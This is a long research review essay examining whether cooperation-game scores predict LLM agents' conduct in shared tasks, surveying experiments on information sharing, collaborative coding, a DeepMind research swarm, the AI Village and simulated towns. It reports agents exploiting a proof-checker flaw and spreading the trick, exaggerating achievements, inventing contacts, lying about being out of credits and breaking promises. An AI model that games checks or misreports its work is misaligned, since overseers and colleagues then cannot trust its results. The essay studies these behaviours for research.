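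Once some workers have moved away from six units, a large withdrawal can be considerate and a small one selfish. Suppose one worker takes only four units while the other nine take six. The team produces about 37, and the project fails. If one of the nine takes ten instead, output rises to about 60, which rescues the project and earns all ten workers their reward. Now suppose nine workers take ten units each. The tenth can free-ride by taking only one. The team still produces about 55, which is enough for the reward, and the tenth worker finishes with 19 points while the others finish with 10.

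A team can fail even when its average withdrawal is ideal. If three members each withdraw ten units and two withdraw none, the average is the ideal six units, but the team produces nothing.

Kumar and colleagues defend the game as a model of a real pipeline, in which what one team spends affects the teams after it. They call the skill it measures resource conservation. That interpretation holds if most models withdrew more than six units, because those that withdrew less were then closer to the best outcome. If most withdrew fewer than six, the negative coefficient means that the models contributing least to the joint product wrote the best reports. The paper plots each model's average but gives no table of the values. It also fits one line through all the models, so if they fell on both sides of six, the coefficient combines these two opposite cases. The researchers could settle this with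 their existing data by estimating separate slopes for withdrawals below and above six.

In four of the six games (weakest-link, collective risk, O-Ring and public goods), larger numbers went with less complete reports. Those numbers stand for effort, gifts and withdrawals, which have little in common as social behaviour. A habit of answering with large numbers, whatever the question, would also explain this pattern. The study controls for model size and the ability to follow instructions, which should remove part of the effect of such a habit but perhaps not all of it.

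### Generosity the scores misread

Two other games have a milder form of the same problem. In the collective-risk game, some small models gave about nine tokens a round when one would have been enough. If all ten players do that, they contribute 900 tokens to meet a threshold of 100, and each keeps about 10. If nobody gave anything, each would keep 50 on average. The study measures cooperation by average contribution, so the highest scores go to groups that did worse than complete free-riders would have. Without this game's three results, four results favour cooperation, seven count against it, and one is unclear.

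In the public goods game, the score is the number of tokens a player puts in its group's pool. A player who gives a token to the global pool gets back 0.15 of it, compared with 0.4 from the group pool, so it gives up more and also helps the other group. Yet a model that gave everything to the global pool would score zero. Counting only the group pool is defensible because that pool creates more total value, but the score then measures both how willing a player is to give and how well it picks the efficient pool.

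Wrong group sizes in the first version's prompts add to the confusion. The prompt for the commons game with sanctions gives the number of people sharing the pool as eight, while the plain commons prompt gives the correct ten. With eight people, a player would get back 0.375 of a token for each one left in the pool, instead of 0.3, so a model using that figure would expect to lose slightly less by holding back in the sanctions game, even without any fines. Both the figure of eight and the four group members in the paper's payoff formula for the public goods game would fit an earlier design with two groups of four.

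The wrong group size in the public goods prompt probably had little effect on the results. The alternative wording gives the right size, and across all the games the two wordings produced nearly the same average distance from the best outcome. Kumar and colleagues also deliberately varied group size and found no clear effect on play. The mistake matters most for conclusions drawn from comparing the two commons games, because it means they also differ in the number of players.

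### Models that take more from the commons

Models that take a lot in one commons game probably take a lot in the other, so the sum of the two games' coefficients should be more reliable than either alone. Kumar and colleagues found similar overlap among their ability tests and dropped a science test because its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those on the knowledge test. They kept both commons games to see whether models respond to the threat of a fine.

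The sums below, calculated from the published coefficients, are the expected changes in the report for a model that takes one standard deviation more in both games.

| Analysis | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | −0.028 | +0.195 | +0.170 |
| Revision | −0.045 | +0.131 | +0.354 |
| Revision, in two stages | −0.042 | +0.157 | +0.229 |

The sums have the same signs in all three analyses, though some of the separate coefficients changed sign. Models that took more from the commons wrote fuller and better-presented reports that were slightly less accurate. This pattern is only suggestive, because the accuracy figures are small and the paper doesn't give enough information to calculate intervals for the sums. If the pattern is real, a buyer who chose the more restrained model would get a less full, less well-presented report that was perhaps slightly more accurate.

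In the first version, Kumar and colleagues proposed as an explanation that models inclined to take more resources produce more at each stage of the project. If so, the models that take the most in the games should also use the most tokens on the project. A rough comparison of model families suggests the opposite. Over all six games, the Gemma 4 and OLMo families came closest to the best outcome for the group, and Granite 4 and Nemotron were furthest from it. On the project, the four Gemma 4 models used between 301,000 and 668,000 tokens a run, against a median of 164,000, and one of them used the most of any model. Every Granite 4 and Nemotron model used fewer than 120,000. The pattern didn't hold for every cooperative family, since the two OLMo models were also below the median.

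Gemma 4's token use doesn't mean it is selfish. Money was seldom short in these projects, and a capable agent may use more tokens because it keeps working on a problem that a weaker one abandons, rereading a growing set of documents at every step. Still, token counts are the study's closest measure of how each model treated a shared resource, and they provide no evidence that restraint in a game carries over to shared projects.

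### Forty-one models, not 3,473

The 3,473 conditions in the revised analysis come from only 41 models, so they amount to far fewer independent observations, and the published intervals are probably too narrow.

Statisticians correct for this by measuring how alike the observations within a group are. If each model has *m* reports, and any two reports by the same model have a correlation of *ρ* after the equation has accounted for everything it includes, the standard error of a game coefficient should be larger by a factor of

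√(1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

The paper doesn't report how strongly reports for the same model correlate. If the correlation is 0.3, then with 85 reports per model, standard errors are about 5.1 times as large as they would be if the reports were independent, so the 3,473 observations are worth about as much as 133 independent ones. The uneven number of reports per model would push that multiple up to nearly 6.

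Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the game scores vary only between models, but their revision corrects for this only in the analysis of what affects play in the games. That analysis now includes a separate adjustment for each model, which absorbs lasting differences that nothing else in the equation explains. The first version adjusted only for model families. The change in the intervals between the two versions shows how much this can matter.

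| Effect on distance from the group's best outcome | Interval, first version | Interval, revision |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | −0.053 to −0.050 | −0.099 to −0.016 |
| Reasoning model | 0.024 to 0.034 | −0.067 to 0.110 |
| Theory-of-mind prompt | −0.043 to −0.033 | −0.040 to −0.030 |

In the revision, the intervals for size and reasoning, which are fixed for each model, became about 28 and 18 times as wide. The interval for the theory-of-mind prompt stayed the same width, because the researchers tried the prompt on every model and so that comparison doesn't depend on how many models there are. The revision also added six models and a mathematics score, which may account for part of the change. In the first version, reasoning models clearly played further from the best outcome for the group, in line with the earlier finding that they free-ride, but in the revision there is no clear difference.

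The printed equation for predicting reports has no such adjustment. Adding one would widen the intervals less than in the games, because there are fewer observations per model. With a factor of 5.1, the interval for the O-Ring result on accuracy would run from about −0.051 to +0.005. It would include zero once the correlation passed about 0.2. The O-Ring intervals for quality and completeness would exclude zero even with a correlation of 0.5.

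Very few of the six results for cooperation and the eight against it would remain. None of the five accuracy results would be clear. Only the two quality results for the commons games would stay well away from zero, and they point in opposite directions. Two results for the collective-risk game would be borderline. The 15 coefficients therefore don't seem to show whether cooperative models write better or worse reports.

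### Predicting a model nobody has tried

A buyer wants to know about a model that wasn't in the study. The natural test is to fit the equation without one family of models, use it to predict the marks for that family's reports, and compare these with the real marks. Repeating this for each of the 12 families would show how large the errors usually are, and whether the game scores reduce them once ability and size are in the equation. Kumar and colleagues report no such test. Even their two-stage analysis uses the same models to fit the equation and to judge the fit.

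An equation with six game scores and five general characteristics can fit 41 models fairly well by chance. It therefore probably explains more of the variation among those models (53% for quality) than it would among new ones.

When revising the paper, the researchers could have tested the first version's equation by using it to predict how the new Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 models would do before adding them to the data.

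A good part of the reversal in the weakest-link results probably reflects how unstable the estimates were. The new models are more capable than most of the others and might work differently, which could have explained the reversal, but they supplied only about 6% of the conditions in the revised study. Most of the additional data came from models already in the first version. Adding the mathematics score as a control may also have contributed.

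Errors in marking matter less than this, except for accuracy. The O-Ring effect on accuracy is 0.023, which is less than a tenth of a point on the judge's five-point scale. The two AI judges' average accuracy marks differed by 0.14, six times as much. If GPT-5.4 mini marks some models more harshly than others, a bias much smaller than that gap could create or erase the effect. This is less of a concern for quality and completeness, where the judges agreed more closely and the O-Ring effects are seven to ten times as large.

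### A good report doesn't show who was a good colleague

The judge receives a description of the task, the correct findings and the finished report. It doesn't see the messages between teams, the requests they made or what each of them spent. All three outcomes therefore measure team performance rather than conduct. One item in the marking scheme comes closer to measuring conduct, because a report must draw on the other teams' work to get a top mark for quality. But a writer can do that whether or not those teams were helpful.

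The teams also consist entirely of copies of one model. This is a sensible way to start because each team's score can be attributed to a single model, but it can't show how good a teammate that model is to others. A model that takes too much leaves less for its own copies, so the score combines the effects of its selfishness and its skill. Putting one copy in a team of different models would help separate the two.

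The study's one measure of how agents treated each other was the rate of cooperative and self-interested words in their team discussions. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the word themes was significantly linked to play in the games, although deference came close (*p* = 0.053). Before the correction, four of the themes had intervals that excluded zero. In those results, models that played closer to the best outcome for the group deferred to colleagues more and gave them more credit, but they also claimed more credit for themselves and talked less about looking after resources.

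The test was too weak to rule out a real link. Terms for joint action, the most common theme, appeared about 16 times per thousand words. The interval for the difference between a model that always plays for the group and one that plays the selfish equilibrium runs from 21 fewer to 57 more, so the test could have missed a difference as large as the average rate. The instructions also asked agents for brief, constructive messages, which leaves a selfish model little room to sound selfish. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that word lists can miss subtler changes and say they are releasing their data so others can look for them.

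Words may be the wrong thing to count anyway, since they don't always predict results. When Keluskar and colleagues prompted agents to be disagreeable, the agents' language changed a great deal, but the results of coding teams hardly changed. Someone who read only the messages would have expected those teams to fail.

The agents' actions would be a better record of their conduct. Agents in the Michigan study could ask another team for more work, and researchers could use a log of those requests to count how often the other team complied. They could also use spending records to check whether teams early in the sequence left money for the writers once the budget warning appeared, at least in the runs where money was short. Either measure would directly test the idea behind the games, that agents who take less from a common pool will also spend less of a common budget.

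There is some evidence that researchers can predict agents' actions as well as their teams' scores. Abdurahman et al. (2026) had agents infer one another's traits from their past interactions. The resulting profiles predicted the agents' actions, and on one benchmark the method improved performance by 3–29% over agents that only reasoned step by step. This suggests that agents have habits steady enough to predict. But a cooperative profile comes from a separate set of games, and the study doesn't show that games played beforehand would reveal those habits.

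When an agent fails to send a colleague a file the colleague needs, even a record of the agent's actions doesn't show whether it was unwilling to help or misread the request. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separate these explanations by studying agents that lose nothing by helping, so an agent that understands the task has no selfish reason to refuse.

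## Do agents help one another when helping costs them nothing?

Most cooperation games measure whether a player will give something up, such as tokens it could have kept. But much of the help that colleagues need requires the helper to give up almost nothing. For example, an agent that tells a teammate which file holds the cleaned data still has the data. These games may not show whether agents will give this kind of help.

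### An office where information is free

Yadav and colleagues put ten agents, all copies of one model, in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. A sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it and nothing for the agents that supplied the information.

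The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system. An agent that follows this instruction should answer every request. A selfish agent has no reason either to answer or to refuse.

An agent's best policy is to ask for everything it lacks, send whatever others ask for and submit immediately. An agent asks in one round and submits in the next, so the group can finish about 10 × 2 × (20/2) = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more because copies spread and later tasks needed fewer requests.

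The researchers ran each of eight models five times. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 79% of what the program did. Groups of OpenAI's o3-mini finished 50%, but groups of the more capable o3 finished only 17%. Both OpenAI models are reasoning models, a type that free-rode in an earlier public goods experiment, so that alone doesn't explain the gap between them.

Across all eight models, output had a correlation of 0.16 with general capability (*p* = 0.71), measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Eight models, four of them from OpenAI, are too few to show much. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so capability could help a lot, hurt a lot or make no difference. A more capable model can do worse, as o3 did compared with o3-mini. Of Google's two models, the more capable one did better, and the smaller one, Gemini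 2.5 Flash, finished 30%.

### Automating one side of the exchange

A group of agents can finish few tasks because they don't send what others ask for, don't ask for the right things, or don't submit what they have finished. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues had software take over one side of the exchange at a time.

In one version, the software requests every piece an agent lacks from every listed holder in every round, and the researchers treat any remaining shortfall as a failure to send. In the other, the software answers every request truthfully, so any shortfall must come from how the agents ask and submit. The table gives tasks finished as a share of the program's total, and the share of requests that agents answered truthfully when nothing was automated. The second share can exceed 100% because it includes pieces nobody had asked for.

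| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sending automated | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 108% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 88% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 66% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 77% |

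Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both finished few tasks without the software's help, but testing asking and sending separately showed that they did so for different reasons. Flash sent information readily but asked for it badly, so its groups did well only when the software made the requests, while o3's groups did well only when the software sent the information. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did well in both versions, DeepSeek-R1 did moderately, and GPT-4.1-mini did badly.

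Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini and GPT-5-mini as failing to cooperate. The evidence for this is weak for o3-mini, because it answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated. Automating the requests cut its output by two-thirds. If reluctance to send pieces had been limiting output, extra requests should have left output unchanged or raised it. The software may have given the agents more messages than they could handle, since it asks every holder of a piece even when one copy is enough.

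Automating the sending removes both the chance to refuse requests and the work of reading and answering them. The method therefore separates a failure to send from a failure to ask, but it doesn't separate refusing a request from overlooking it. It also doesn't fully isolate the failure to send, because agents sometimes fail to submit tasks they could complete. With requests automated, o3's agents submitted only 43% of the tasks for which they held every piece. Submitting all of those would have more than doubled their output, though it would still have been low.

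### Did the agents mean to withhold?

Each agent had to write a private note about its strategy every round, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding or bargaining. Such phrases appeared in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of data a bargaining chip, and a GPT-5-mini agent proposed a direct swap. The phrases appeared in 0.1% of o3-mini's notes, which is further evidence against calling it uncooperative.

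The search is crude because it counts any use of the word "leverage". Some of the notes also come from different runs, in which o3-mini finished about 27 tasks on average instead of 103. Still, the gap between o3 and the two best models is too large for unrelated uses of the word to explain, and o3 seems to have treated information as something to trade.

It is less clear whether o3 knew that it would lose nothing by sharing. The standard prompt has no statement that a sender keeps a copy, and its instruction to "transfer" information could suggest giving it away. One o3 agent planned to "await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need". An agent that thought it would lose what it sent would have seen sharing as a sacrifice, even if the researchers did not intend it to be one. It could have discovered its mistake, because in the paper's sample prompt, pieces an agent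 has sent are still on its list.

The prompt also shows every agent a table of each agent's earnings, with its own row marked. This is an odd choice for agents that are supposed to care only about the total, and it may have encouraged them to compete.

### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes. The first stated the best policy in the prompt as three short rules. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of what a task earns. The third hid the earnings table, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes.

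| Model | No change | Rules | Bonus | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. The results only loosely support Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that small incentives fix models that won't cooperate, while explicit rules fix models that can't carry out the task. GPT-5-mini, which they had classed as unwilling, gained more from the rules than from the bonus. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the clearest case of a model that is willing to cooperate but makes poor requests, gained little from the rules. One of the rules is to send information to anyone who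 asks for it, so the rules address unwillingness as well as inability.

The bonus did more than make o3 more willing to share. With it, o3 answered 69% of requests, up from 60%, but it also submitted 77% of ready tasks, up from 45%. Paying for sharing may have clarified what the researchers wanted, as well as giving the agents a reason to do it.

Hiding information helped o3-mini more than either of the other changes did. The earnings table may have made its agents competitive, but the researchers also removed the agents' notes and the public messages, so any of the three removals could explain the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have done worse with less information, though its results varied a lot between runs.

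An operator can act on this without knowing why the agents behave this way. Adding three sentences to the prompt raised output by at least a quarter for five of the eight models, although GPT-4.1-mini still performed very poorly.

### Two agents, two features, one program

Programmers who share a codebase have to do more than send a number when asked, because they must keep each other informed about work that is still changing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 652 tasks of this kind, built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. The features are compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the researchers' own solutions, written separately, edit the same code in conflicting ways. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. Software then merges the two copies, using a small model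 to resolve trivial conflicts such as formatting differences, and runs the tests for both features.

An agent gains nothing by obstructing its partner here, because both fail if their copies can't be merged. Even so, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in only about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features alone. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

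Two later results make it hard to attribute the agents' failures to poor coding skill or the difficulty of dividing work. Khatua and colleagues report, in the version of their paper presented at a conference in October 2026, that the best models still fail about half the time on tasks where each agent can build its own feature alone. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, compared with three out of ten for agents.

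Messages reduced conflicting edits for most models, but agents did not complete significantly more tasks, even though they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents used messages to agree on where each would edit and neglected what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines of a file correctly but never discussed the values that their code had to share. Conflicts were less common when an agent sent a plan in the first turn, occurring in 29% of those runs compared with 52% of the others.

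The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand to find out why they failed. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner weren't following it. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for instance because a direct question went unanswered. With only 50 runs, each figure could be off by 12 to 14 percentage points, so the order of the three causes is uncertain.

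The broken promises in these cases rarely look like bad faith. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code had no such check. The agent had nothing to gain from the false report. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reprints an exchange that comes closer to disregard for a colleague. One agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a merge conflict, and the partner went ahead anyway. But the partner also said it would include the other agent's code along with its own, so it may have thought this addressed the warning.

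### When both halves work but the whole doesn't

In *CooperBench*, the agents know that they are a team, but agents that work for different people may not know about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 155 pairs of requests. In "complementary" pairs, one agent's code has to work with the other's, so they must agree on names and data formats. In "contradictory" pairs, both requests change the same code in ways that clash, although a single solution could satisfy both. For example, one programmer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while another wants to be able to reverse the order.

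The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, based on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent has both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages through a shared file | 20% | 63% |
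| Two at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% |

Three open-weight models showed the same pattern. When two unaware agents replaced a single agent that had both requests, the models' average success fell from 60% to 19% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

Mediratta and colleagues tested each agent's work to distinguish poor coding from poor coordination. In 58% of the cases where Claude agents worked at the same time and failed on a pair of contradictory requests, each agent's half passed its own tests, but no way of combining the halves worked. When a single agent was given both requests and failed, it was nearly always because its code didn't do what the tests required.

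In 88% of conversations about contradictory pairs, the agents discussed the code in dispute, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But the agents left about a third of the messages they received unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before they began editing. Some runs failed even after the agents had agreed on a correct design, because each left the merging to the other or because small style changes caused new conflicts. These agents often tried to keep their commitments and still failed, whereas Khatua and colleagues had found agents that didn't keep theirs.

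Giving the agents each other's requests made the largest difference, but that version also included an instruction to solve both problems together, so some of the gain could come from the broader goal instead of the extra information. An agent that has only its own programmer's request has no instruction to look after anyone else's, so it may neglect the other request because it is doing what it was told.

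One result looks more like poor conduct. When agents took turns and could see who had written what, they overwrote each other's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% when they saw only the current code. Their records suggest they mistook a colleague's edits for failed attempts at their own task. The overwriting agent's own request succeeded about as often as before. The colleague's request succeeded in only 37% of runs with overwriting, compared with 73% of the others.

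Other work also attributes coordination failures to what agents know and when they know it. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) studies pairs of code changes that merge without visible conflict but fail hidden tests because each agent relied on out-of-date information. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem. In its tests, a planner that gave agents separate parts of the code and fixed the merge order worked better than warnings during the work, and vague warnings worked about as well as no warnings.

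Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) found in *The Collaboration Gap* that models that solve mazes well alone can do badly with a partner. A poor team result can also mean that the task didn't need a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared 260 set-ups in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* and found that the advantage of a team depends on the task and can shrink as individual agents improve.

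### What a game about costly sharing would catch

Researchers could plausibly have predicted o3's bargaining from its play in a game. An agent that withholds information when sharing it would lose it nothing is unlikely to give away tokens it could keep, so a model that gives generously in a game should also share information when it loses nothing by doing so. A model that keeps its tokens may still answer questions, so a high score is more informative than a low one about whether a model will share information.

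In a repeated game, the first move would probably be the most informative. o3's notes describe asking first and sharing only in return. This can look like reciprocity and earn a high average score when the partner starts by sharing generously, but ten copies that all wait for someone else to begin share very little.

Most of the failures in the coding experiments would not show up in such a game. The software that runs a typical game collects every player's move and reports the result to all of them before the next round, so no player can miss a message, act on an old version of the pool or forget to ask for its share. Coordination games such as weakest-link are a closer match to the coding experiments, but the Michigan study's prompt named the best choice, while coding agents first have to notice that they and their partner face a common choice. Even a game about keeping promises could mislead,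 because it would test whether players break promises for gain, and the coding agents gained nothing by breaking theirs.

None of these experiments also measured its models in cooperation games, so they don't directly test whether games predict helping. However, three of the models in the information-sharing experiment also played Affonso's games, where GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated most often, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and then GPT-5 Mini. The shares of information requests they answered followed the same order (77%, 66% and 45%), but their groups' output followed the opposite order (6%, 30% and 39%). This is what one would expect if games predict willingness to help but not the ability to get things done. But three models will fall into a given order by chance one time in six. Another table in Yadav and colleagues' paper also gives response rates of 16%, 48% and 55% for what appear to be nearly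 the same runs, and by those figures GPT-4.1 Mini was the least helpful, despite cooperating most in the games.

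## What have agents done in long shared tasks, and could games have foretold it?

The helping experiments gave agents a fixed job and ended when it was done. In longer or more open settings, agents have stolen from one another, pretended to be broke, reported colleagues for cheating and worked together against the company that was testing them. Cooperation games could plausibly have predicted some of this. But one score per model can't explain why copies of the same model behave differently, and it can mislead when agents cooperate against the people they work for.

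### A hundred copies of one model

Google DeepMind asked 100 agents, all running its Gemini 3.1 Pro model, to prove 71 mathematical statements, ranging from simple problems to unsolved conjectures. Clark (2026) quotes at length from DeepMind's paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in *Import AI 472*. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a library to which the system automatically added every accepted proof. The researchers told them to collaborate and forbade cheating. But the first agent to submit an accepted proof claimed the problem and closed it to everyone else, so the agents were also competing.

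After 57 minutes, they had solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic checker that let it claim problems without solving them. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Other agents learned the trick from the fake proofs in the library, and some passed it on in private messages. Only the messages are evidence of willingness to share, because the library published proofs automatically.

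Nine agents used the flaw without hesitation. Five more refused at first but gave in later. Some of these five had seen cheaters go unpunished and decided that the ban would not be enforced, and some had kept losing problems to cheaters while working honestly. Another 24 refused to cheat and objected, and 62 never noticed.

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes one objector that warned other agents privately, filed bug reports and stopped working in protest. Another confirmed the flaw, warned everyone on the public board and left the experiment. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed a stronger check that each proof established the intended statement. But no agent could remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise a cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, nobody read the complaints until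 the run was over.

A game score for Gemini 3.1 Pro could not have predicted which agents would cheat, because all 100 ran the same model and would have had the same score. They differed in the mathematical persona each received, and in what they saw and when. At best, a score could have predicted how many would cheat. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it probably wasn't a one-off, but testing such a prediction would require knowing how many agents cheated in each run.

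Results for a related model suggest that a game might have predicted more cheating than occurred. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Flash almost never cooperated after its partner had defected. An agent that responded to cheating the same way would have joined in once it saw others cheat, but only five of the 29 agents that initially refused to cheat later did. The comparison is loose, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is a different model and some objectors may never have been tempted. For example, according to the public warning, all the problems were already gone, so by then its author had nothing left to gain by cheating.

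Complaining about cheats is more like monitoring than generosity, so a game with sanctions would match it better than one that only counts the tokens players give away.

### The AI Village

The DeepMind researchers recommend giving groups of agents ways to settle disputes and impose graduated penalties. In the AI Village, a public experiment with models from several developers, agents that could expel a colleague expelled an innocent one.

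*Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, by Tekofsky, describes agents that built a computer game together. Each day a secret die roll made some of them saboteurs, who had to sneak in references to eggs. DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to see the word "egg" in the blank spaces of its code. The other agents all voted with DeepSeek, although GPT-5 was never a saboteur. Willingness to punish can harm a team if the agents judge badly. A game that shows every player's contribution doesn't test that judgement, because the players already know who free-rode.

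Sage, a British non-profit, has since April 2025 run the AI Village, where each agent has its own computer, internet access and a place in a group chat. By December 2025, 19 models had taken part, and the agents had spent 20 to 80 hours on each of 16 goals, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Claude models did best on nearly every goal but exaggerated their achievements. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 neglected their goals to work on spreadsheets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was convinced for two weeks that it was trapped, when in fact it was clicking in the wrong places.

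Most of these are differences in performance, but some agents harmed their colleagues by sharing false information. o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents believed it, and the group lost more than eight hours. Sage removed o3 after months of similar errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken software led other agents to doubt their own computers.

In Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing experiment, Gemini's groups did best among the eight models, while o3's did badly, largely because its agents withheld information. The experiment could not have predicted the trouble in the Village, because the agents in it started with correct information and more honest sharing could only help. In the Village, o3 would have done less damage if it had shared less.

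The agents were also generous when Sage didn't want them to be. Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, says in Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* that agents in head-to-head contests often share answers and help one another. In a contest to play the most computer games, agents announced which games they were beating, and others that copied them scored higher than they would have alone. When Sage reran the contest without this sharing, agents stuck with whichever game they had tried first. A model's generosity in a laboratory game might well predict this sharing, even though it spoiled the contest.

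Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, calls the Village a field experiment. Its results depend heavily on the outside world. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025, but in 2026 more capable models raised only $510, mainly because fewer people were following along to donate. The drop therefore doesn't show that the agents had become worse at working together.

Sage also runs only one copy of each model, and that copy keeps its memory from one goal to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded software errors in its memory and came to expect more of them, so it blamed the software for its next misclick, which a fresh copy might not have done. Tekofsky acknowledges that you can't tell from the Village whether an agent's behavior comes from the model itself or from what has happened to that copy.

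### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports on five simulated towns with ten agents each. In four of them all the agents ran the same model, and the fifth had a mixture. The simulation has several copies of each model, but they live together and influence one another. Emergence AI built the simulation, chose the measures and ran the study. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes the company as an enterprise AI start-up.

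Each town had more than 40 places to visit and was due to run for 15 days. The agents had over 120 tools and could pass laws by a 70% vote. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents could still break them. An agent that ran out of energy died. The table shows punches, thefts and arson as a share of all the actions the agents took.

| Model | Survivors in its own town (of 10) | Violations in its own town | Violations in the mixed town |
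|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini also played Affonso's games, where Gemini cooperated 56.8% of the time and GPT-5-mini 6.3%. In the shared task, all the Gemini agents survived and all the GPT-5-mini agents died, which fits that ranking. But the Gemini agents attacked, robbed or burned about 13 times as often as the GPT-5-mini agents, which reverses it. The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes and used few of the tools, so they may have died because they didn't know what to do rather than because they refused to help one another. With only two models, a random ranking would also be right half the time.

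Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's games, which fits the lack of violence in the town of its successor, Sonnet 4.6. However, cooperation changed so much from one release to the next at both OpenAI and Google that a predecessor's score is only weak evidence of how a newer model will behave.

Copies of one model also behaved very differently within the same town. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, Flora and Mira committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, while Anchor committed three. Violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions and 0.6% of Anchor's, a gap as large as the one between the Gemini and GPT-5-mini towns. Because these agents ran the same model, the gap must come from something else, possibly their roles, their neighbours or luck.

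Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and say the broad outcome was the same each time, so the differences between towns are less likely to be due to chance alone. But they give figures for only one run of each set-up, so readers can't check how much the results varied. The ten agents in a town also aren't independent tests, because a single theft can start a feud that involves all of them.

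The paper's main claim is that an agent's behaviour depends on the other agents around it. Grok's violations fell from 4.6% of actions in its own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, and the researchers suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained it. Elsewhere, however, they describe that same majority as committing many violations. Grok may instead have had fewer violent neighbours to fight with. Claude's rate rose from zero to 0.04%, but the increase comes from three acts by one agent.

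The Claude town had no violence or theft, but it had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent announced that it had run out of credits and would shut down unless others sent some, although the town's records showed that it had credits left. These agents were free-riding on others' generosity. The Grok town had only four such cases, but it died out within four days, so its agents lived at most 40 days in total, compared with 150 in the Claude town. On average, Grok agents each told this lie at least 0.10 times a day, and Claude agents 0.12 times. Claude's higher total may mostly reflect its agents' longer lives.

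### Cooperating with whom?

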